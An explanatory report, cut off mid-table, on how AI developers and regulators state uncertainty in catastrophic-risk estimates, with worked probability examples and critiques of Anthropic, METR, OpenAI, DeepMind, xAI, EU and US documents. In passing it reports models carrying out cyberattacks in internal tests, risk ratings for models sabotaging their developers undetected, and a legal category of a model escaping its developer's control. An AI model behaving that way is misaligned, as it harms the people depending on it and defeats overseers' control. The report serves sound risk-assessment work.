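# How Developers Should State Uncertainty Ranges in AI Risk Estimates and Safety Cases

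## What an uncertainty range says about an AI risk

An uncertainty range is an interval or upper limit, stated with the probability that the true value lies within it, for example "between 3 and 12 accidents a year, with 90% probability" or "less than 1 in 1,000 per year, with 95% probability". Engineers and weather forecasters use such ranges because an estimate alone doesn't show how far off it may be. Companies that build advanced AI systems now publish estimates too, for example of the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, but these are often just a word such as "low", with no range.

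Ranges are also often missing from more ordinary AI testing. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed published fairness tests of AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the time the results came without any estimate of variability. Under a common legal rule, hiring is unfair if one group's selection rate falls below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. In the paper's illustration, the expected ratio stayed at 85%, but a wider spread around it made an unfair outcome over 60% more likely.

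### Safety cases and risk reports

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" case for a given application in a given environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). AISI expects a safety case for AI to combine experiments, mathematical and conceptual arguments, facts about the company, and evidence that a red team, people with a strong incentive to break the safeguards, failed to do so. In 2024, AISI thought that nobody could yet write a full case for models far more capable than those available then. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the 2026 paper by Feakins and colleagues, argues that AI developers rely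 too heavily on tests run shortly before release. It argues that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that a good test result is only one step in the safety argument.

A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models as of a stated date. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Each report describes how the company's models might cause catastrophe, the evidence about what they can do, the safeguards, and the risk that remains. Outsiders sometimes check the reasoning. For example, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. The reports still rest largely on what the company chooses to disclose about itself, a limitation that the research organisation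 GovAI raises in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic (2026) says on its website that these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the policy doesn't require a number or a range. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first trial report, put the risk from models acting against their developers' intentions at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for that kind of risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can tell that the risk went up, but not whether it doubled or grew a hundredfold.

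### A thousand attempts and no success

A fictional developer has a new model. Its testers build a replica of a power company's network and try 1,000 times to get the model to carry out a complete cyberattack on it. Every attempt fails. The developer plans to offer the model to the public for a year and wants to publish a sentence about the risk that someone will use it to cause a major blackout.

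A model's failure to complete a task in testing doesn't prove that it cannot do it. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) illustrates this problem with laboratory mice. If a hundred mice receive a low dose of a chemical and none falls ill, the result shows with high confidence that the true illness rate isn't high, since a high rate would have produced sick mice. It doesn't show what the rate is, and telling one very small rate from another would take thousands of mice.

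The developer is in the same position. A model that succeeds on average once in 10,000 tries would still have about a nine in ten chance of producing no successes in the 1,000 test attempts. If the public made a million attempts during the year and succeeded at the same rate, the model would complete about 100 attacks.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Part of the developer's uncertainty comes from chance, which risk analysts call aleatory uncertainty. The same model can give different answers to the same request, so even someone who knew the exact success rate could not say whether attempt number 1,001 would work. The rest comes from lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. The developer does not know the success rate, or whether its testers were as good as the attackers will be. Wilson and colleagues point out that further study can reduce epistemic uncertainty but cannot eliminate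 chance.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference between missing information and randomness with a story about some people in Los Angeles who put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If someone had asked the man whether reaching in was risky, he would have said certainly not. He would have said this because he didn't know about the snake, not because anything about it was random. Anyone who knew it was there would have judged the risk very differently.

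The two kinds of uncertainty also behave differently as the number of attempts grows. Over a million attempts, luck mostly evens out, but a mistaken belief about the success rate doesn't, because the same error applies to every attempt. A developer can therefore be nearly certain of what its test measured and still be badly wrong about the year ahead.

Evaluators can show lack of knowledge by giving the probability itself as a range. In an example from Wilson and colleagues, an evaluator who might have put the chance of a model producing inaccurate information at 40% instead puts it between 25% and 50%. This range means the evaluator believes the event is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin flips, and at most as likely as getting heads in one flip.

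### Risk as scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Kaplan and Garrick proposed that anyone who asks about a risk is really asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a list. Each line holds a scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

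For the fictional developer, one line might be a criminal who blacks out a town for an afternoon, and another a state-backed group that blacks out a region for a month. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. A 1-in-10 chance of ten deaths and a 1-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths both come to one expected death, but few people would regard them as the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of that much damage or more.

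Nobody can list every scenario, so Kaplan and Garrick added one more line to the list for all the scenarios that nobody has thought of, and asked what probability to assign to it. The fact that none of these scenarios has happened yet is always available as evidence, but its strength depends on the length of the record. A few weeks with a new AI model provide very little evidence compared with decades of experience with similar reactors.

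The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) adopts the definition as a working definition and notes its use in nuclear power in particular. But *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) argues that it is too vague to support an analysis by itself, since the likelihoods on a list are not probabilities until someone scales them to add up to one. In practice, the developer's list has to include a year in which nothing goes wrong, which Kaplan's 1997 version covers with its "as-planned" scenario.

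For ranges, the most important part of Kaplan and Garrick's paper is its distinction between frequency and probability. They use "frequency" for how often something happens over many trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of belief. They define the scale for belief using a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons, mixed and drawn blindfolded. A probability of 0.632 means being as sure of an event as you would be of drawing number 632 or lower. The same scale applies to events that will happen only once.

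They combined the two in a format they called "probability of frequency". If the developer's year of deployment were run many thousands of times, some share of those years would include a major blackout. That share is the frequency. Nobody knows it, so the analyst spreads probability over its possible values. The single likelihood in each triplet becomes a curve, $p_i(\phi_i)$, where $\phi_i$ is the frequency of scenario $i$. The analyst can use the curve to say, for example, "we are 90% sure that the yearly rate is below 1 in 1,000". The rate measures chance in the world, and the 90% measures how sure the analyst is about that rate.

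It is easy to mistake such a bound for the probability of harm. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the safeguards work, in which case the yearly rate is 1 in 10,000. The other 10% is for the possibility that they do not, in which case it is 1 in 100. She can truthfully write that she is 90% sure the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Her probability of a blackout in the coming year is the average of the two rates, each weighted by how much she believes it:

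$$0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.00109$$

The probability of harm, 0.00109, is slightly more than 1 in 1,000, so it is higher than her 90% bound on the rate. More than nine tenths of it comes from the case that the bound leaves out. A reader also can't work out the two rates from 0.00109 alone, which is why Kaplan and Garrick thought a single number was not enough to convey the idea of risk.

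They also believed that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same curve. This is hard to accept as a description of practice in AI, where AISI reports that researchers disagree strongly about how likely severe harm is and how well particular safety methods work. A reader of a range therefore needs to know whose belief it expresses and what evidence that person had.

### Confidence intervals, credible intervals and upper bounds

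The word "confident" is ambiguous here, because statisticians use it in a technical sense that differs from Kaplan and Garrick's. A 95% confidence interval is the output of a procedure. If the developer repeated its whole test many times and applied the procedure each time, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true success rate. The 95% describes the procedure, so it does not justify saying that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in the one interval the developer got.

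A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time, but that doesn't mean a reader should be 95% sure of any particular interval. For example, a developer could ignore the test results and choose a range at random, reporting "between 0% and 100%" with 95% probability and "between 101% and 102%" otherwise. These ranges would contain the true rate exactly 95% of the time, yet a reader would know that the first must be right and the second is impossible. Ordinary procedures are far more sensible, but their 95% means the same thing.

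A 95% credible interval lets an assessor say they are 95% sure that the true rate lies within it. "We are 90% sure that the yearly rate is below 1 in 1,000" is a statement of this type. To calculate the interval, the assessor starts from a prior, which is a set of beliefs about the rate before the test, and updates it on the results with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. A colleague who starts with a more pessimistic prior will get a different interval from the same 1,000 attempts, even if both calculate correctly.

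Either kind of range can be one-sided. A range with only an upper bound starts at zero, which suits safety work, where the worry is that the rate is too high. With no successes in 1,000 attempts, the usual calculation puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 3 in 1,000. The developer can treat higher rates as poorly supported by the test, but it cannot offer 3 in 1,000 as its best estimate, since the true rate could be zero. It also cannot tell from the bound how high the rate is if it exceeds 3 in 1,000.

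All of these ranges are also calculated as if the test were representative of real attacks. They account for the limited number of attempts, 1,000, but not for the possibility that the testers were less skilled than next year's attackers or that the replica was harder to break into than the real network.

### Coverage and calibration

The coverage level of a set of ranges is the share that should contain the true value. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a range each day for the next day's highest temperature, such as 14 to 19 degrees, with a coverage level of 90%. Over 200 days, the temperature should fall inside the range on about 180. If it falls inside on only 130, the ranges are too narrow and the forecaster is overconfident, while 199 would mean that the ranges are too wide and the forecaster is underconfident.

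Calibration is the same idea for stated probabilities in general. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. A well-calibrated forecast is not necessarily useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is well calibrated but does not help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Methods for scoring ranges therefore reward narrowness as well as calibration.

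The forecaster can check each range against a thermometer every evening. A developer that publishes two to four risk reports a year, with one 95% range in each, should expect a miss only about once every five to ten years, so it would be slow to discover that it was overconfident. A worse problem is that nobody ever observes the yearly rate of a rare disaster. A year without a blackout is likely whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20.

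### What the developer still has to settle

The 1,000 failed attempts leave the fictional developer with these questions:

- What is the claim about? The event could be one completed attack, a blackout of a certain size or a number of deaths, and someone has to be able to tell afterwards whether it happened.
- How high could the success rate be, and does the answer change if many of the 1,000 attempts were near copies of each other?
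- Did the testers bring out everything the model can do?
- How does a success rate per attempt become a risk per year, when nobody knows how many people will try or how skilled they will be?
- How much room should the range leave for a mistake in the argument itself, such as a grading program that overlooked a success?
- Should the coverage level be 90%, 95% or something much stricter?
- If no blackout ever happens, how will anyone find out whether the range was too narrow or too wide?

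## How developers and regulators state AI risk today

Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic published at least five documents that rate the risk of catastrophe from its models. Every overall rating is a word or a short phrase. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI mostly classify what a model can do and leave readers to infer how risky it is. The European Union's rules call for developers to estimate the probability of harm, but allow them to state it as a word rather than a number.

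### Anthropic's ratings

The October 2025 pilot report focused on Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when work on the report began. Bowman and colleagues called it a risk report rather than a safety case because it described the risk they found and didn't claim to meet a level set in advance. They supported the rating with two further judgements, also in words. They were "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught.

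METR (2025) reviewed the pilot and recorded that by "very low but not negligible" Anthropic meant that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, but "significant" is also undefined.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same rating for sabotage, which here means a model tampering on its own with the systems or decisions of an organisation that uses it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month extended the ratings to four kinds of catastrophe:

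| Kind of catastrophe | Rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research that speeds up dangerously | "Very low" |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | "Very low but not negligible" |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

Only the last of these separates the size of the risk from the company's uncertainty about it, as a numerical range does. "Low, with substantial uncertainty" could mean a yearly chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 5,000, or between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50. A health ministry would prepare very differently for the second range.

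The February report contains one relevant number, in a footnote. Anthropic concentrates on the versions of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2% to at least 3%. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, this describes the consequence of a scenario, not its likelihood. The company illustrates likelihood with two cases. It would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed what they did, and "highly plausible" if models worked like senior technical staff with very little oversight. Opus 4.6 fell somewhere in between.

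Anthropic also distinguishes what it calls marginal risk, which its own models add to the risk from other companies' models, from the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. If three rivals already sell a model that can help someone build a weapon, a fourth such model may add very little risk, even though the total is high. Anyone who puts a number on a risk has to choose between the two first, because a range for the marginal risk doesn't tell readers the total.

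In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model released in April, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating was still "very low", so the rating alone did not show the increase. Anthropic also wrote that it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

The August change to "low" applied to misalignment, which largely overlaps with sabotage. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, three of which had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

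Incidents like these can raise a rating in two ways. Suppose a company's best estimate of the yearly risk was 1 in 10,000, and it was 95% sure the true rate was below 1 in 1,000. After an incident, it might decide that its best estimate was ten times too low. Or it might keep its best estimate but realise it understands its models less well than it thought, and move its 95% limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. "From very low to low" could describe either change, but the first calls for stronger safeguards, while the second calls for both stronger safeguards and better tests.

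The August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also grades the individual claims behind the misalignment rating. The grades include "very unlikely", "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat likely" and "likely". This is more informative than a single verdict, because a critic can attack one claim at a time, but the vagueness grows when a reader combines them. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment which the company has failed to notice is "very unlikely". Another is that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. A reader who takes these to mean 1% and 70% gets

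$$0.01 \times (1 - 0.70) = 0.003$$

for the chance that such misalignment exists and the defences fail. A reader who takes them to mean 10% and 55% gets

$$0.10 \times (1 - 0.55) = 0.045$$

which is 15 times as high. Neither reader has misread the English.

Anthropic has a numerical threshold for automated research. SiliconANGLE reports that the company would start to worry at "a doubling of the pace of progress" compared with the pace before AI began to speed up the work. Anthropic judged that it hadn't reached that point, but said it was "less confident" of this than before. It didn't express that confidence as a number.

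Anthropic also had to revise an old rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for contractors for eleven months, and that the company's August report downgraded its February rating. The February report had listed real-time filters among the main protections against weapons misuse. Even a carefully calculated range for how well the filters worked could still have been wrong, because the calculation would have assumed that the filters were on.

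### What METR concluded

METR reviewed the pilot report and then parts of Anthropic's reports in March, May, October and November 2026. It has mostly found fault with the argument for the rating rather than with the rating itself.

In the pilot, which set the pattern for later reviews, both METR and an internal Anthropic team agreed with the assessed level of risk but, as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge, raised doubts about some of the argument and evidence. For its March review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy and examined both the 11 February version and a revision Anthropic sent on 3 March. It used Anthropic's evidence and its own measurements of how long a software task the model could complete.

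The May review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was harsher. It concludes that the report does not adequately support the claim that the risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research, in any field, was very low. The claim could still be true, but a reader who sees only the words "very low" can't tell how well it is supported.

Anthropic had based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if all 16 people in such a survey agree that a model can't replace a researcher, up to about 17% of similar staff could disagree, using the usual 95% confidence limit. That figure describes only what staff believe. Most of them could be wrong about the model, and surveying more staff wouldn't rule that out.

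In June, before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved, and METR (2026) couldn't set a proper bound without more hard tasks. METR still judged the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its results fitted the existing trend and partly because it misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. METR added that a more confident assessment would take more time, tests and information from the developer.

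This statement is more useful than "low" because it specifies a task, a standard of reliability and a project length, so a later test could show it to be wrong. But "likely" could still mean 60% or 95%, and the difference matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to release the model.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the August rating for misalignment. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, and did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out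 misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Expressed as a range, that verdict has a low best estimate and no established upper limit. Suppose two assessors both give 1 in 10,000 as their best estimate of the yearly risk. One is 95% sure that it's below 1 in 1,000, while the other is 95% sure only that it's below 1 in 20. Both could agree that the risk is probably low. The reviewers complained about the gap between these two limits, which the company's rating has no place to record.

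Their reason for agreeing is also temporary, because a rating that depends on what models can't do will lapse as models improve. Such a rating also requires an upper limit on the models' abilities, which METR's tests in June had failed to find for Mythos 5, one of the two main models in the August report.

The November review covered automated research again, this time with much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July, the date the report covers, were low, but finds it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

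It's hard to tell how far Anthropic and METR disagreed, because neither gave a probability. Anthropic thought that it hadn't crossed the line but was less sure than before. If both put the chance that it had at 30%, Anthropic could honestly write "not met" and METR could honestly write "plausible". The same words would also fit estimates of 5% from Anthropic and 60% from METR.

In a companion study, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers had "significant uncertainty" about it. Kaplan and Garrick expected rational people with the same evidence to reach the same curve.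 Outside readers can't check whether that holds here because they don't have that evidence.

Comparing companies is harder still, because each assesses itself in its own terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that applied one assessment to four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents that the companies use internally.

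In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that the claims companies now make about AI risk are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish far more evidence. She also thinks it's hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly start to improve itself much faster.

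If nobody can bound the risk, a published range may be falsely precise, but that is a better argument against narrow ranges than against ranges in general. An assessor who believes a sudden jump in ability is possible can give a wide range, or a range that assumes no jump and a separate probability for the jump. Either would be more informative than "low". Cotra's point does apply to a developer that publishes an interval without the evidence behind it, since readers would still have to take the estimate on trust.

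### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

Other developers build their frameworks around thresholds. They describe a dangerous capability, test whether a model has it, and add safeguards if it does. The published result is therefore "yes", "no" or "not yet".

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented new ones. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For AI that improves itself, a model reaches the Critical level if it achieves a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. But the framework doesn't set an acceptable probability of severe harm. Safeguards have to "sufficiently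 minimize" the risk, and company leaders decide what is sufficient after hearing from an internal advisory group.

When OpenAI is unsure whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, it acts as if the model has. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. This caution protects people whatever the exact probability, but it doesn't show how close the decision was. OpenAI might have thought there was a 10% chance that the model had crossed the threshold, or a 60% chance, and knowing which would help outsiders interpret the next model's classification.

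Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated in September 2025, lists "critical capability levels". The company's testers also set a lower "alert threshold" for their early warning tests, so that a model triggers an alert before it reaches a critical level. The gap between the two is a safety margin. The right size for this margin depends on how much the tests might underestimate a model's capabilities and how fast models improve between rounds of testing. Both quantities are uncertain, and a developer could state a range for each.

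Of the three, xAI, now part of SpaceX, came closest to setting a plain numerical limit. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 allows release if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. The limit for dishonesty is 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true.

A limit like this is easy to check, but the framework leaves out the uncertainty in the measurement. A model that answers 8 of 200 restricted queries has a measured rate of 4%, so it passes the 5% limit. But the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 7%, so the test doesn't show that the true rate is under 5%. To show that at the 95% level, the model would have to answer no more than 4 of the 200, which is a far stricter rule under the same written limit.

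The limit also applies to how often the model answers dangerous questions, not to how much harm the answers could cause. A model that answers 1 in 25 such questions may be harmless if the answers are poor, but very dangerous if they're good, because a user can ask 25 times.

Developers also differ in what they count as catastrophic. Anthropic uses the word for existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, while OpenAI's severe harm begins at thousands of casualties. An event could therefore meet OpenAI's definition but be too small to meet Anthropic's. If both companies described their risk as "low", or as "below 1 in 1,000 a year", they would be making claims about different events.

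### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks that could spread across the whole European market. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

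Four measures in the safety and security chapter are relevant to uncertainty ranges, chiefly Measure 3.4. It requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk but lets them choose the format. The code's examples include a single word such as "moderate", a pair of phrases such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and a matrix with a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. The fictional developer with 1,000 failed attacks on a replica power network could therefore meet the format requirement by writing "unlikely, high". If it gave a range of percentages instead, the code wouldn't require it to state how sure it was that the true value lay within that range.

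Under Measure 1.1, a developer forecasts when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. A tier is a step on a scale of dangerous capabilities. The forecast may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer has to explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. The forecast may draw on forecasts that several companies have pooled. In March 2026, the signatories' taskforce discussed producing pooled forecasts twice a year.

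These forecasts are easier to check than estimates of catastrophic harm, because the outcome usually becomes known. If a developer is 90% sure that it will reach the next tier between March and December 2027, everyone will know by January 2028 whether it did. Twice-yearly forecasts from several companies could produce a record of hits and misses within a few years. However, the developer partly controls the outcome, because it can delay a model and decides how to test whether a tier has been reached. Misses would also tend to cluster, since an unexpected jump in AI progress would make most companies' forecasts wrong at once.

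Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin between the assessed risk and the acceptable limit. When setting the margin, developers must consider how things might change after the assessment, how safeguards might fail, and what could be wrong with the assessment itself. The code gives two examples for the assessment itself: tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

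The code comes closest to demanding calibration when it mentions historical accuracy, but current practice makes that standard very hard to meet. Suppose a developer reviews ten upper bounds that it stated with 90% confidence and finds that the truth exceeded three of them. It expected one miss in ten, so it has some reason to widen its margin. If it had given ten ratings of "low" instead, it couldn't count its misses, because "low" doesn't specify what would count as one.

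Under Measure 7.2, a developer that decides to go ahead with a model must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, give details of the safety margins, and describe foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. For example, the fictional developer could write that its estimate assumes attackers no more skilled than its own testers, and that the estimate will no longer hold if someone publishes a tool that makes the model markedly better at hacking. The measure does not require the developer to say how probable such a development is.

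Developers send the full reports to the Commission's AI Office. The code calls for public summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a developer could give regulators a careful range but publish only a one-word description of the risk.

### American rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Qualifying incidents include expert-level help with a biological weapon and a model escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic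 risk assessment. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of the risk from models they use internally.

So the law gives exact numbers for harm but none for likelihood. "Material" could cover a 1 in 100 chance or a 1 in 100,000 chance. The law's threshold for harm is also far lower than the one in Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic addresses the statutory definition in separate compliance documents. Readers therefore shouldn't take "very low" in a risk report as an estimate for the incidents the California law covers.

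SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation and an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The rule may discourage developers from giving ranges, because a prosecutor could compare "below 1 in 10,000" with a company's internal estimates, while "low" is hard to prove false. The exception should protect an honest range that turns out to be wrong, but a cautious lawyer might still prefer "low".

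New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", so someone would have had to decide how much risk is unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's disclosure-based approach. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These reports could eventually help assessors estimate how often things go wrong, because they provide a count of near misses.

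The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the most explicit advice on uncertainty, but following it is voluntary. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023 recommends that organisations identify and document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, and report "measures of uncertainty" with their test results. It doesn't recommend a coverage level.

The table compares these documents in the versions described above.

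| Document | Requires a probability of harm? | Requires a range? | Requires a coverage level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No, words are enough | No | No |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | No, it sets capability levels | No | No |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* | No, it sets capability levels | No | No |
| xAI's *Risk Management Framework* | No, it limits rates on tests | No | No |
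| EU code of practice | Yes, but a word such as "unlikely" is enough | No, optional for harm and for timelines | No |
| California's SB 53 | No, it asks for a summary of the assessment | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* | Voluntary, and in any format | Voluntary, for test results | No |

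## Writing a risk claim that can later be judged right or wrong

Readers can judge a claim like "the risk is 2%" right or wrong only if they know what would have to happen, by when, and with which models. *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as ICD 203, is a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies. It tells analysts to state the likelihood, timing and nature of whatever they predict, partly so that others can check their accuracy later.

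### Two estimates from one researcher

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at "greater than 10 percent" over the next ten years (Fortune, 2026). He believed the risk from current models was low, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. He worried instead about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which might emerge once AI systems help build better and better successors.

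The two estimates are compatible because they cover different systems and periods. Hubinger didn't publish a breakdown, but some made-up figures show how one could work. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence will exist within ten years, and a 22% chance that it would then kill everyone. The same person puts the risk from today's models at 1 in 10,000. The total is about

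$$0.5 \times 0.22 + 0.0001 \approx 0.11$$

Nearly all of that 11% comes from systems nobody has built yet. Dividing it by ten to estimate this year's risk from today's models would give about 1%, which is at least a hundred times too high.

When one finding depends on another, as here, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) advises authors to consider rating the cause and the effect separately. The note is for authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. Splitting the estimate lets critics say which part they reject. For example, Nathan Lambert argues in his newsletter, Interconnects, that people who expect AI to improve itself explosively underrate the human bottlenecks in building models. This is an objection to the 50%, not the 22%.

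"Greater than 10 percent" is also only a lower limit. An estimate of 11% would fit it, and so would 90%.

### What to pin down

Hubinger did name his event clearly. Lambert credits him for writing "kill all humans", because people often mean very different things by "existential risk". "Doom" is just as vague, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls it a catch-all for several kinds of catastrophe. Axios cites Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". We can't tell from these estimates which of them is more pessimistic, since things could go really badly and leave most people alive.

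The fictional developer's "major blackout" has the same problem. It needs a minimum size, such as 100,000 people without power for 24 hours. A lower minimum raises the probability without any change in the model. Standard safety tests won't help developers much with defining severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and that 14 of those 36 gave a principled reason for where they drew the lines.

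Yu and colleagues also want testers to call their results an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability". By that rule, zero successes in 1,000 attempts is an observed frequency, while the developer's claim about a year of public use is about a probability.

Developers should state which safeguards the claim assumes and which versions of the model it covers, including whether it covers the unfiltered version that employees use or a stolen copy. If the estimate assumes working filters and the filters turn out to have been off, as happened with Anthropic's contractors, readers need to know that the estimate never applied.

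"Within a year" can mean that someone misuses the model within a year or that the harm happens within a year. An attacker could use the model in June to find a weakness in a power company's network, then wait two years before exploiting it to cause a blackout. This attack would count under a one-year claim about misuse but not under one about blackouts, though the developer might not learn of the misuse until much later.

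The developer also has to choose between stating the total risk and stating the risk that its own model adds. The total is much easier to check. After a blackout, investigators may be able to establish from chat logs that the attacker used the model, but they can't observe whether the same attacker would have succeeded with a rival's model. A developer that publishes the added risk should therefore publish the total next to it, because the added risk alone is almost impossible to check.

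Finally, developers should state whose belief a risk estimate represents. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Hubinger gave a personal estimate, not a company forecast. "We" in a company report is less clear, because it could mean one executive's decision, the average of twelve specialists' estimates, or a sentence that nobody on the team objected to strongly enough to change. If four of the twelve specialists thought the risk was ten times higher, readers should know that too.

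### Words tied to percentages

Many organisations describe uncertain events in ordinary words but give each word a fixed meaning. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, adopted a scale of such words in its 2018 guidance on uncertainty analysis. The table compares it with the scales in the IPCC guidance and ICD 203.

| Phrase | IPCC | ICD 203 | EFSA |
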